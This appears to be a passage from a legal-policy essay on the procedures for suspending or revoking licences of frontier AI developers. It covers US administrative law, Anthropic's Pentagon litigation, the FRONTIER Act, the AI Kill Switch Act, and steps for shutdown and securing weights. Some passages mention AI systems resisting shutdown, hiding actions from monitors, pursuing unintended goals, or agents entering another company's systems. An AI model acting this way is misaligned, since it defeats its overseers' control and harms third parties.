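Section 558(c) also keeps a licence for a continuing activity in force until the agency decides on its renewal, if the company applied in time. A regulator that had given Birch a six-month licence could not end it by leaving the renewal application unanswered.

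### Who decides, and how sure they must be

An inspector who has spent 60 days building a case against Birch is a poor judge of whether the case is strong. When a federal statute requires a hearing on the record, the Administrative Procedure Act bars investigators and prosecutors from taking part in the decision, except as witnesses or counsel in the open hearing.

This rule does not apply to the heads of the agency, who may approve an investigation and later decide the case. In *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), the Supreme Court allowed a state medical board to investigate a doctor and then hold the hearing on whether to suspend his licence. The Court held that combining these roles does not by itself violate due process, although proof of actual bias would. A new AI regulator might have few staff who understand frontier security. If eight of its twelve experts worked on the investigation, only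 four could advise on the decision. The law could let the regulator borrow hearing officers and technical advisers from other agencies.

The regulator normally has to show only that its version of events is more likely than not to be true. In *Steadman v. SEC* (1981), the Securities and Exchange Commission had permanently barred a mutual fund manager from working with investment advisers. He argued that such a severe sanction required "clear and convincing" evidence. The Supreme Court disagreed, because the Administrative Procedure Act sets the more-likely-than-not standard for formal hearings.

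Suppose the evidence makes it 65% likely that Birch's director knew his answer was false. The regulator would win under the ordinary standard and probably lose under the higher one. In 100 cases with evidence this strong, the regulator would punish about 35 companies whose directors believed their answers if it used the ordinary standard. Under the higher standard, about 65 companies whose directors lied would probably go unpunished.

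Congress can choose a different standard of proof for AI licences. California courts require clear and convincing evidence before a state board can revoke a doctor's licence. A sensible compromise would require clear and convincing evidence for revocation but keep the ordinary standard for suspension, which can be lifted later. However, a company that destroyed its records would then find it easier to keep its licence, unless the law let the tribunal treat the missing records as evidence against it.

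On appeal, an American court does not usually hear the witnesses again. It asks whether substantial evidence supported the agency's findings, which is an easy standard to meet. But since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), courts have decided for themselves what a statute means instead of deferring to the agency's reading. Birch would therefore have a better chance arguing that its false answer was not "material" than arguing that the director never lied.

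### Fines and juries

*SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) makes some fines harder to impose. The SEC had fined a hedge fund manager and his firm $300,000 for securities fraud through its own hearing process. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that they were entitled to a jury, because the charge resembled fraud at common law and the fine was meant to punish.

A fine for lying to an AI regulator would face the same objection, but a fine for missing an audit might not, because it doesn't resemble any old common-law claim. The Court did not overrule *Atlas Roofing* (1977), which had let an agency fine employers for breaking new workplace-safety rules.

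The Court also did not decide whether a company can demand a jury before it loses a licence. The regulator would argue that revocation ends a permission the government created and collects no money. The company would answer that revocation for a false statement punishes fraud just as a fine does, and costs the company far more.

If the regulator's argument is right, *Jarkesy* might lead officials in a hurry to suspend a licence when a fine would be enough. They could suspend Birch's licence through their own hearing in 72 days, but would need a jury trial to collect a $10 million fine from Birch. Congress could make this less likely by requiring the regulator to explain, in every suspension, why a milder sanction would not have worked.

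### Secret evidence

A regulator may hold evidence that it does not want the company to see. The leading case is *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014). CFIUS is the US government committee that reviews foreign investment. Ralls, an American company owned by two Chinese nationals, had bought four wind-farm projects in Oregon near a Navy training area. After CFIUS found a threat to national security, President Obama ordered Ralls to sell them. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that the government should have shown Ralls the unclassified evidence and let it respond, but could keep the classified evidence secret.

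Secret evidence should be a less common problem with conduct grounds, because most of the proof comes from the company's own logs and emails. But an intelligence agency might find a developer's stolen weights on a foreign server and refuse to reveal how it found them. The regulator could then use the secret evidence to start an inquiry, and prove the company's fault with a security warning from the company's own files. If the only trace of a theft was in classified material, the regulator might have to either hold an unfair hearing or not bring a case.

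British courts sometimes appoint a special advocate, a security-cleared lawyer who can challenge secret evidence on a party's behalf. The advocate normally cannot discuss that evidence with the party after reading it, which makes factual mistakes hard to find. For example, an engineer at the company might see that a log came from a test server, but the advocate would have no reason to suspect it.

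### Europe and Britain

The EU does not license frontier developers. The nearest equivalent to suspending or revoking a licence is in Article 93 of the AI Act, under which the European Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights would give the company a hearing before any measure that harmed it, access to its file (subject to confidentiality) and written reasons. Article 47 of the Charter guarantees a remedy before an independent tribunal.

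Article 94 of the AI Act adds more specific rights, taken from EU product safety law. The Commission must state the exact grounds for a measure and, unless the matter is too urgent, give the developer at least ten working days to reply.

The European Convention on Human Rights, which also binds Britain, protects "possessions". In *Tre Traktörer v. Sweden* (1989), officials revoked a restaurant's licence to serve alcohol over discrepancies in its accounts for alcohol sales. The European Court of Human Rights ruled that the business interests that depended on the licence were possessions. It found the revocation severe but proportionate, but held that Sweden had violated the right to a fair hearing because the company could not challenge the decision in court. The case suggests that a European government can revoke a licence over bad records if a court can review the decision.

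Some British appeals allow a fuller review than American ones. For example, a gambling company that loses its licence can appeal to a tribunal that can replace the Gambling Commission's decision with its own. This better protects the company if the regulator weighed the evidence badly, but the appeal takes longer.

### Anthropic's supply-chain-risk designation

In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and two courts have since disagreed on whether the Pentagon treated the company fairly. The case shows how courts treat a government sanction on a frontier developer, although the designation did not withdraw a licence and Anthropic could still sell to private customers.

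The dispute began over a contract. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of its model Claude, but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the Pentagon to designate the company and told military contractors to stop doing business with it. On the next business day, an official wrote a four-page memo justifying the designation. Hegseth made formal determinations under two statutes on 3 March, and the Pentagon notified Anthropic on 4 March.

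Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* explains that Anthropic challenged one designation in a district court in California and the other in the D.C. Circuit because the designations were made under different statutes.

| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Section 4713 of Title 41 |
| Whose conduct can create the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
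| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the government by 2–1, 25 September |
| Was a chance to respond afterwards enough? | No | Yes |
| Position in late November 2026 | Permanent injunction against the government | Designation in force, rehearing request undecided |

In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin applied the *Mathews* factors and found that both sides' interests could be weighty, so she looked closely at the procedure the Pentagon had used. The main concern in the memo was that Anthropic might shut off or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic's undisputed evidence was that it could not reach a model once the Pentagon had deployed it and that the Pentagon tested each new version first, and the government no longer defended the claim. Judge Lin concluded that Anthropic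 could have corrected the misunderstanding if it had received notice.

Judge Lin took the rule on notice partly from *Hesai*, an August 2026 D.C. Circuit decision about a company that the Pentagon had labelled a "Chinese military company". Unless the government can show urgency, it must tell the company what it proposes, disclose the unclassified material and accept at least a written reply. She found no urgency in Anthropic's case. The day after the designation became final, Emil Michael, the official who had written the memo, emailed Anthropic to say they were "very close" to a new contract.

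Michael had also been negotiating that contract with Anthropic. Pentagon rules assigned the risk assessment to a different official, the under secretary for intelligence. Judge Lin treated this as one of several procedural breaches and declined to call them harmless. She also ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it.

Judge Lin's ruling would help a developer facing the loss of its licence, but it does not settle what procedure a regulator owes a licensee. She relied on Anthropic's reputation and its right to compete for government work, and did not decide whether the company had lost any property. She applied section 558(b), which limits agencies to sanctions that the law authorises, and not the warning rule in section 558(c).

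The majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) found no violation of due process. Section 4713 normally requires notice and a chance to respond before a designation, but an agency head can delay both for an "urgent national security interest", which Hegseth had found. The majority held that the Pentagon had notified Anthropic promptly and then given it a fair opportunity to contest the exclusion. MLex's *Anthropic says DOD 'decision' can't substitute for pre-decisional process* (2026) reports Anthropic's objection that the Pentagon's further decision in June could not repair the lack of process in March.

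The courts also differed over whether earlier notice would have helped. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that Anthropic's petition quotes the majority as finding that earlier notice "would not have affected" Hegseth's decision. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, notes that in this case too the government had abandoned its claim about altering deployed models. The majority thought it enough that Anthropic trained Claude and could in theory supply updates.

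The breadth of the two statutes explains much of this difference. Judge Lin read section 3252 as covering covert sabotage by an adversary, so it mattered whether Anthropic could tamper with a deployed model. The D.C. Circuit read section 4713 as covering restrictions that a supplier openly builds into its product, whatever its motive. Anthropic admitted building such restrictions, so there was little left to correct at a hearing. A right to be heard protects a company much less when the ground is so broad that the company's best evidence cannot defeat it. This is another reason to write narrow grounds for revoking an AI licence.

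Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented in the D.C. Circuit because she did not think the statute covered a contractor's open enforcement of its restrictions (Formosa Deportiva, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*), and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

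### Speed and political misuse

A regulator might object that 72 days is too long to wait when a developer has lied about its security. The developer's lawyers could also extend the 72 days to a year by asking for more time at every step.

The early steps provide much of the benefit and can be quick. Notice, access to the file and a written reply take 38 days on the invented timetable, and the reply period could be shorter, since the EU's minimum is ten working days. These steps would catch a mistake like the one in Michael's memo. The law could set firm deadlines for the later steps and let the hearing officer refuse extensions.

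Such a delay may do little harm even when the government claims urgency, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that the Pentagon allowed 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from its systems, so two weeks for a written reply would have added little. The government's best answer is that it also wanted contractors to stop using Claude immediately, during a military conflict, when a refusal by the model might have led to deaths.

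Appeals take much longer than replies. The D.C. Circuit expedited Anthropic's case but did not rule until 205 days after the Pentagon's notice. In April it had refused to pause the designation, contrasting the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with judicial interference in wartime procurement, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. According to Mondaq, the judges accepted that Anthropic could not recover its losses from the government if it later won. A developer that expects to win on appeal may therefore still suffer most of the harm, which makes fair treatment before the initial decision more valuable.

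That protection matters most when officials have a political motive. The president and Hegseth announced the sanctions on Anthropic before anyone had written the memo justifying them. Judge Lin saw this as evidence of a predetermined result, although the D.C. Circuit's majority rejected Anthropic's claim of retaliation. A licensing law could forbid officials to announce a sanction until the company has replied. Even Thayer (2026), who criticised Judge Lin's decision for the America First Policy Institute, agreed in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that officials should not be able to end judicial review by invoking national security.

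An official could still misuse the power by singling out a company he disliked for a real breach, even with proper notice and a fair hearing. The hearing would establish that the breach happened, but might never reveal that four other companies had done the same and received only a warning. To show this, the company would need access to the regulator's decisions in similar cases, with trade secrets removed.

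Congress could also make it harder for politicians to influence the hearing. In formal proceedings, the Administrative Procedure Act forbids interested people outside the agency to lobby the decision-makers privately about the merits of the case. In *Portland Audubon Society v. Endangered Species Committee* (1993), a federal appeals court held that the ban covers the president and White House staff. But the ban applies only where a statute requires a hearing "on the record", so an AI licensing law would have to include those words.

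## Suspending a licence before a hearing

The ordinary procedure takes 72 days, which is too long if thieves are still copying a developer's model weights. The regulator then needs an emergency power to suspend the licence before a hearing. If the regulator is wrong, the company loses sales until somebody corrects the mistake, so the law has to limit both the grounds for using this power and the time the company waits to be heard.

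### When American courts accept it

In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), the agency that insures American bank deposits had suspended a bank president without a hearing because a grand jury had indicted him for crimes of dishonesty. The statute entitled him to a hearing within 30 days of requesting one and a decision within 60 days after that, so a decision could have taken 90 days from his request. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the procedure. It reasoned that an important public interest can justify suspending someone before a hearing if there is substantial assurance that the suspension is not baseless. The indictment provided that assurance because a grand jury independent of the agency had found probable cause.

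An AI regulator will rarely have an indictment to rely on. The closest substitutes are the company's own logs or incident report, or the approval of a judge who has read them. A single anonymous tip would give less assurance.

A licence suspension imposed before a hearing must be followed promptly by one. In the harness-racing case, *Barry v. Barchi*, the Court accepted that the failed drug test let New York suspend the trainer before a hearing. But the state lost because its law did not assure him of a prompt hearing afterwards, and he could have served all 15 days of his suspension before anyone decided whether he was at fault. An AI law that allowed a ten-day emergency suspension and a hearing a month later would have the same defect.

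### Pilots and casinos

The Federal Aviation Administration can suspend or revoke a pilot's or an airline's certificate immediately if it finds that safety requires it. The holder has 48 hours to ask the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate agency, to review whether there is an emergency. The Board must decide within five days. If it finds no emergency, the holder can keep flying during the appeal, which the Board must finish within 60 days.

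This procedure separates urgency from guilt. Deciding whether a company can safely carry on for two months takes much less evidence than deciding whether it broke the law, so an outsider can do it within a week. The aviation agency has also used emergency orders against people it accused of falsifying records. Even old falsified maintenance records can be dangerous, because passengers may still be flying in the aircraft they cover.

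Britain's Gambling Commission may suspend a licence when it opens a review, or during one, if it merely suspects that the company has broken a licence condition, failed to cooperate with the review or become unsuitable to hold the licence. These grounds mostly concern the company's conduct, and under a similar rule an AI regulator could suspend Cedar's licence on the day Cedar withheld its release logs.

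The Commission's policy on suspension is more cautious than its legal power requires. It suspends only when it reasonably believes that nothing else would deal with the alleged breaches while it investigates, and it tries to talk to the company first. A company can challenge the suspension before a panel of Commissioners, who are not employees of the Commission. The panel meets "as soon as reasonably practicable", though a frontier developer with sales of $55 million a day would want a fixed date. Respondents to a consultation wanted that phrase clarified and asked whether the suspension would stay in force during a challenge, but the Commission kept its wording.

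### The calendar in the FRONTIER Act

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, introduced in the US House of Representatives in July, would let the Secretary of Commerce stop or restrict a developer's work on a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", and it sets dates for doing so. The Secretary would first issue a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination and takes effect when the developer receives it.

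The Secretary would normally have to give the developer notice, a chance to fix the problem and a chance to be heard before issuing the order. If the danger was too imminent for that, the Secretary would have to explain why in writing and promptly offer the chance to fix the problem after issuing the order. Every order would have to describe the acts or circumstances that create the risk and state what would end the restriction.

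Suppose the developer waits until the last day to ask for a hearing, and Commerce takes all the time it has to decide.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | Commerce serves the provisional order |
| 3 | Congress must have a copy by now |
| 10 | The developer asks for a hearing, on the last day it can |
| 40 | Commerce's decision on the hearing is due, and Commerce issues a final order |
| 130 | The final order lapses after 90 days, unless Commerce renews it |
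| 220 | A first renewal of 90 days runs out |

If Commerce issued no final order, the provisional order would lapse on day 45. The Office of Rep. Trahan mentions only that limit in its summary, but the bill's text can end the order sooner. A provisional order also lapses seven days after Commerce decides on the hearing, so its last day is

> day 45, or the day of the decision plus 7, whichever comes first.

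If the developer asked for a hearing on day 1 and Commerce decided on day 20, the order would lapse on day 27. Commerce has 30 days to decide, so if the developer asks on day 1, the order should end by day 38. A developer that asks after day 8 has no guarantee that the order will end before day 45, so it has good reason to ask at once.

Commerce could not keep the developer waiting by refusing to decide. It cannot issue a final order until it has ruled on the hearing, and it cannot issue a second provisional order against the same activity unless the facts are materially different. Each time it renews a final order, it must make a new written finding based on the current facts. The developer can apply at any point to have an order lifted, and Commerce must answer within 14 days.

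### Burden of proof and the courts

At the hearing, the Secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order and give the developer all the information behind it. The bill does not define the phrase, but federal rules on suspending government contractors use it to mean information that supports a reasonable belief. This is a lower standard than "more likely than not", which applies in formal hearings. A low standard is defensible for a 45-day order, but the same hearing would also allow Commerce to issue a final order, which it could renew indefinitely.

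The Secretary could also choose the hearing officer, so the department that issued the order would decide whether the order was justified. Under aviation law, a different agency conducts the first review.

No court could review a provisional order until Commerce issued a final one, except on constitutional claims. The exception covers claims that section 8 or the Secretary's authority under the Act is unconstitutional. It is less clear whether it covers a developer that accepts the law but objects that officials applied it unfairly.

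A developer might therefore never get a court to rule on a mistaken order if Commerce let the order run for 45 days and never issued a final one. A complete 45-day stop would cost a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion about $2.5 billion in sales.

After a final order, the developer could sue in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which would have to set a schedule within ten days. Suing would not automatically pause the order. The judge could pause it during the case, which is called a stay, but only after finding it arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful.

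A reasonable argument for keeping judges out at first is that, if a model were about to help someone release a pathogen, a stay granted by mistake on day 2 could lead to deaths. The bill could address this concern and still close the gap in judicial review by letting a developer challenge a provisional order after it lapsed.

### Why a lie would not trigger section 8

The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" risk of a single incident on the scale of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model helping to make certain weapons, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Establishing this risk requires showing what the model can do or is likely to do, so this is a capability ground, or at best a mixed one, for example when the danger arises because the developer has removed a safeguard.

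The lie Birch's director told about an agent that read a worthless file could not support an order under section 8. Cedar's refusal to hand over its logs could not support one either, because nobody knows whether the logs record anything dangerous. The Secretary could treat either as a reason to distrust the company's reassurances, but would still need other evidence of the catastrophe.

Section 8 might not cover even a theft of model weights. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk mentions a developer's "storage" of a model, but section 8 applies only when the danger comes from development, deployment or internal use. If thieves were copying a finished model from a server where nobody was using it, the developer could argue that none of those three activities had created the risk.

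Congress could add a separate emergency power for conduct grounds, but it might conflict with section 8. Section 8 would be the only means by which any federal official, including the president, could restrict a model substantially because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A regulator that suspended a developer for an uncorrected security fault would probably cite the danger to justify acting before a hearing, and the developer would reply that only section 8 allows a restriction for that reason. The bill preserves other laws that expressly refer to section 8, so a licensing statute should include such a reference.

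### A judge's order or a secretary's order

Anthropic's draft bill would leave the decision to suspend a model to a court from the start. CNA reports that the Commerce Department could ask for a halt, but only a federal judge in Washington, D.C. could order one, and no other agency could suspend a model. The law firm Baker Botts, in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), describes the text as an early, private draft and notes that no incident the leading laboratories have disclosed has caused widespread deaths or more than $1 billion in damage.

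Going to a judge need not be slow. Federal judges can issue temporary restraining orders within hours, in extreme cases before hearing the other side, and those orders normally last no more than 14 days. If the draft allowed the same, the company would get an independent check without much delay. However, while a judge can tell from a server log in an afternoon that a file is being sent outside the company, they would need experts to decide whether a model is about to cause 50 deaths. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block* notes that the thresholds are high and that a company the law would regulate wrote them.

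The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) gives the power to the Secretary of Homeland Security, who would act through the government's cybersecurity agency after consulting other officials. The bill requires a "covered incident" to have already happened, although Asianet Newsable's account of it concentrates on what a system is capable of. Covered incidents include unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or does $100 million in damage. They also include a system sabotaging an instruction to shut down, concealing its actions from a monitor, or pursuing a goal nobody intended.

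| | FRONTIER Act, section 8 | Anthropic's draft | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who orders the halt | Secretary of Commerce | A federal judge | Secretary of Homeland Security |
| What must be shown | A present or impending catastrophic risk | A foreseeable, imminent risk of similar size | An incident that has happened |
| When a court can consider it | After a final order | Before any halt | On a petition within 60 days of the order |
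| Is a lie by the company enough? | No | No | No |

The Kill Switch Act comes closest to a ground that needs no model evaluation, because it relies on a past event, which is easier to prove than a future risk. But the Act covers only what the system did, so it would apply to a model that hid its actions from its developer but not to a developer that hid those actions from the government.

The trigger for the order is also very broad. It could cover the OpenAI model that uploaded a file in order to cite it, because that model arguably pursued a goal that nobody intended. The order would have to be proportionate to the incident, which should rule out closing a company over an uploaded file. But a company that thought an order disproportionate would have little immediate protection. It would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force in the meantime.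 The Secretary would have five days to reply, and silence would count as a refusal.

Those periods match the ones in aviation law, where a different agency gives the answer. The bill also sets no expiry date for an order. It requires notice and an opportunity for a hearing before the government can fine a company for defying an order, but not before it issues the order.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, expects such a power to do more harm than good. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), he calls it "very unlikely" that the government could use the bill immediately to solve a cyber intrusion, and thinks officials are far more likely to misuse it. The events of July partly support him, because OpenAI itself took at least nine days to connect its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion, and a Secretary could hardly have known sooner.

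That is also an argument for faster reporting. The Kill Switch Act allows 15 days to report an incident. A monitoring tool flagged the agents' activity on 27 June. If the Act had covered internal tests, which it probably does not, and the 15 days had started then, OpenAI's report would have been due on 12 July, after the agents had entered Hugging Face's systems. Under the FRONTIER Act's 72-hour limit, it would have been due on 30 June, leaving 11 days to stop the test.

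The Kill Switch Act may advance first. Broadband Breakfast reports that its author, Representative Ted Lieu, wanted the House to pass it before the outgoing Congress ended in January, and that House Democrats had just elected him to their fourth-highest post. The bill was still in committee in late November.

### Anthropic's models in June 2026

The Commerce Department's action against Anthropic in June is the closest a frontier developer has come to an emergency suspension. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the department's letter arrived at 5.21 p.m. on 12 June and gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials believed they had learned of a way around the models' protections.

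The letter's ban on foreign nationals extended to Anthropic's own staff, but CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that it did not order a general shutdown. *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), published by the press-release service EIN Presswire, says Anthropic cut off every user because it could not reliably check nationalities in real time. Its other models stayed available. A partial ban can therefore become a total one if the company has no practical way to apply it only to the people it covers. Officials might discover this by talking to the company first, even for an hour.

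The News International reports that the government lifted the restrictions on 30 June and that Anthropic restored access the next day. The restrictions had lasted 18 days.

Commerce owed Anthropic very little process because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most decisions under the export regulations from the Administrative Procedure Act. The exemption removes the written warning required by section 558(c) and the usual route to court.

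Section 8 would have given Anthropic more information but not necessarily a faster result. On the first day, the company would have received a description of the danger and the conditions for lifting the order. If it had applied on 13 June to have the order lifted, it would have been due an answer by 27 June, three days before the restrictions actually ended. But no hearing decision would have been due within 18 days, and a court could have ruled only on a constitutional claim.

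Section 8 might not have prevented what Commerce did either. It would forbid other legal routes only when the reason is an imminent catastrophic risk. If Commerce had said it wanted to keep sensitive technology from foreigners, it could have argued that the export rules still applied. The sponsors of the Kill Switch Act cited the June action when they announced their bill, but the bill does not restrict the export power.

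### Which misconduct cannot wait

Commerce acted in June because of its beliefs about two models. A regulator acting on a developer's conduct would have to decide which kinds of misconduct are too urgent for the ordinary procedure. That decision should depend on whether harm is continuing or about to happen, and whether a suspension would stop it. The seriousness of the breach is a poor guide, because some of the worst breaches are over by the time anyone discovers them.

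| Conduct | Act before a hearing? | The narrowest useful order |
|---|---|---|
| Thieves are copying weights through a flaw the company has left open | Yes | Disconnect the servers that hold the weights |
| The company's agents are inside someone else's systems and staff have not stopped them | Yes | Stop the agents and cut their internet access |
| The company is about to publish a model's weights without a required approval | Yes, because nobody can recall them | Block the publication |
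| Staff are deleting logs that inspectors have asked for | Yes, but not by suspending the licence at first | Preserve the logs and give inspectors a copy |
| Thieves copied weights last year and the company has since closed the flaw | No | None |
| A director lied about an incident that has ended | No, unless the lie hides a continuing danger | None |
| The yearly audit is late | No | None |

Destruction of evidence calls for urgent action because a deleted log may be impossible to restore by the time of a hearing. But suspending the licence would not protect the logs, since the same staff could still delete them. An order to preserve and copy the logs addresses the problem more directly. The Kill Switch Act would require a company that receives an emergency order to preserve the model's weights and operating records, a duty missing from section 8. If the company kept deleting files after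 a preservation order, the regulator would have good reason to suspend the work that the files concern.

The regulator also needs less certainty to issue a narrow order. Suppose each day of continued copying carries a 1% chance of $10 billion in harm, or $100 million a day on average. A full suspension would cost the company $55 million a day, while disconnecting one group of servers would cost it $5 million a day. The regulator should then order the full suspension only if it is more than 55% sure that the thieves are still copying, but could disconnect the servers if it were just over 5% sure.

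The example has an awkward feature, which is that the $10 billion depends on what the stolen model can do. If the regulator had to prove that figure, the dispute about capability would return through the question of urgency, even though the breach itself was a conduct ground. The law can avoid this by listing the events that count as urgent, as the statute in *Mallen* did with indictments. A clause for a licensing law might read:

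The regulator may suspend part of a licence before a hearing if the licensee's records show one of three dangers and the licensee has not stopped it. The dangers are that someone is copying a frontier model's weights without permission, that the licensee's system is inside another person's computers without permission, or that the licensee is about to publish weights without a required approval. The suspension may cover only the work that must stop to end the danger, and it lapses after 14 days unless a judge extends it.

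A thief took Alder's newest model, but Alder had closed the account by the time it reported the theft, so its licence could not be suspended under this clause. The same is true of Birch, whose agent had left the other company's server months earlier. Both companies would go through the ordinary procedure.

Cedar's case is harder because the clause depends on the company's records, and a company that wanted to hide a continuing theft could refuse to show them. If the regulator has specific evidence of a listed danger, such as a sample of the weights on a foreign server, and the company refuses to show whether the danger has stopped, the law could allow the regulator to assume that it has not. A company whose logs showed that the danger had stopped could end the suspension the same day by opening them. Without specific evidence of a listed danger, Cedar's refusal would be a serious breach but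 not an emergency.

Officials might still invent an emergency against a company they disliked. Requiring a judge's approval within, say, 48 hours of any emergency suspension would make this harder. This requirement suits conduct grounds better than the risk assessments judges would have to make under Anthropic's draft, because the judge would only need to read the logs and decide whether the copying or intrusion was continuing, or the release was still planned. Some judges would approve almost anything that officials described as urgent, particularly at night and with only one side present, so the company should be able to go to court within a few days and argue that the danger was over or had never existed.

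## Carrying out the decision and allowing a return

After a regulator issues a suspension order, engineers have to halt the training run, and most of them work for the sanctioned company or for the cloud provider that rents it computers. The regulator therefore has to specify each step, who takes it and how an outsider can check it.

### The shutdown, step by step

Suppose the regulator has revoked Cedar's licence because Cedar destroyed the release logs that it had three times refused to hand over.

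| Step | What Cedar must do | How an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Stop training | Halt each run and save its current state | The data-centre operator reports idle chips and lower power use |
| 2. Limit internal use | Close staff and agent accounts, except for listed safety and security work | Inspectors compare the open accounts with the list |
| 3. Close customer access | Refuse new customers at once and close old accounts on a timetable | The cloud provider reports the traffic |
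| 4. Secure the weights | Count the copies, delete spares and lock up the rest | An independent custodian holds one of the keys |
| 5. Keep the guards | Go on paying security and safety staff | The regulator sees the payroll |
| 6. Preserve records | Turn off automatic deletion and copy the logs | The regulator holds the copy |
| 7. Verify compliance | Open sites and systems to inspectors | Inspectors compare Cedar's records with the cloud provider's |

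Cedar should secure its weights and freeze its logs within the first hour, while engineers are still halting the training run, because angry or frightened staff may copy or delete files. Someone must also guard the half-trained model that the halted run leaves behind.

The AI Kill Switch Act would prepare companies for several of these steps. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, they would have to keep the ability to refuse new requests, block accounts, cut a system's computing power and disable individual capabilities. Officials could check compliance through audits, operating data and on-site inspections. But Homeland Security would have no direct access to a company's servers, so the company itself would carry out the order and confirm that it had done so. That is reasonable when a model has malfunctioned and its developer is honest, but it would not work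 well for Cedar, which lost its licence because inspectors could not rely on the company.

Cloud providers and data-centre operators can supply independent evidence. Suppose Cedar rents 100,000 AI chips and needs 5,000 of them to keep serving hospitals. The regulator could order the provider to switch off the other 95,000. A training run that takes three months on the full cluster would take about five years on the remaining chips, so Cedar could not secretly train another model of that size. It could still fine-tune an old model or run many agents, and inspectors would need logs from inside the cluster to notice. If a company owns its data centres, there is no outside provider to give evidence. Its electricity supplier could show that a site's power use had fallen, but not what the remaining chips were doing.

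### Why a sudden stop can raise risk

Revoking Cedar's licence for poor security could lead to the theft that the regulator feared. If Cedar's income ends on the day it loses its licence, it may stop paying the people who protect its models, and the engineers who watch for intruders would look for other jobs. The weights would still be on its servers, and a foreign intelligence agency would want them as much as before.

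American bank regulators deal with a similar problem by paying staff to stay. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which takes over failed banks, took control of Silicon Valley Bank on 10 March 2023. Late that day it offered employees 45 days of work at one and a half times their salary, according to Reuters' *Silicon Valley Bank staff offered 45 days of work* (2023). Bloomberg's *SVB's New Owner the FDIC Gives Workers 45 Days of Employment* (2023) reports that an FDIC spokesperson called asking staff to stay standard practice.

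The same offer to 200 security and safety staff with an average salary of $400,000 would cost about $15 million, which is less than seven hours of revenue for a developer that takes in $20 billion a year. The offer might still fail, because employees of AI companies may hold much of their wealth in shares that revocation would make worthless. Paying the bonus only at the end of the period would give them a reason to stay.

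Customers can also suffer, as happened when the export order of June 2026 took two of Anthropic's models offline. One of them, Mythos 5, had been available only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Those partners lost access without notice, and a first group of American organisations regained it only after the government approved them on 26 June. Steptoe's *The AI in Your Practice Can Vanish by Government Order* concludes that firms should not let anything critical depend on a single model. A hospital may find that hard, because changing the model inside its records software requires retesting the software.

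A sudden stop can also interrupt an agent halfway through a task, such as moving patient files between databases. Unless the agents themselves are the danger, the order should give the company a few hours to let them finish or to reverse what they have done.

### Custody of the weights

Deleting Cedar's weights would stop anyone from running them, but nobody could restore them if Cedar won its appeal. Deletion could also destroy evidence, and inspectors could never be certain that it had reached every copy.

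A safer option would be to encrypt the remaining copies and divide the keys between Cedar and an independent custodian, so that neither could run or move the model alone. Cedar would still own the weights. One working copy could keep serving hospitals from an isolated system. Petrie and colleagues propose chips that would encrypt weights before they left the device, so that only approved chips could decrypt them. Until such chips exist, encryption protects only the copies that someone has found.

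The government could hold the weights itself, but then officials would gain a powerful model whenever they revoked a licence. *A frontier AI company should shut down*, an internet forum post, predicts that the US government would demand the weights, chips and research of any large developer that closed, though this is only one person's guess. A licensing law could remove the temptation to revoke a licence to get the model by forbidding the government to run any model it holds in custody, except to keep essential services going.

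Suspending or revoking a licence doesn't work for weights that the developer has already published, because nobody can recall them. The regulator could ask hosting sites to remove the files, but that would only make new copies harder to find. With open models, the regulator has to act before publication.

### Who and what an order binds

A company that wanted to keep operating could move its model to another firm or country. Section 8 of the July US House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act would address much of this. An emergency order would bind the developer, its affiliates, and their successors and assigns (those who take over their business or property). It would also bind anyone else who knew of the order and joined in the forbidden activity, such as a cloud provider that kept the model running.

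| Attempt to avoid the order | Would section 8 cover it? |
|---|---|
| A sister company runs the model | Yes, as an affiliate |
| A directly owned subsidiary runs it | Probably, but the wording is weak |
| A buyer takes over the model | Yes, as a successor or assign |
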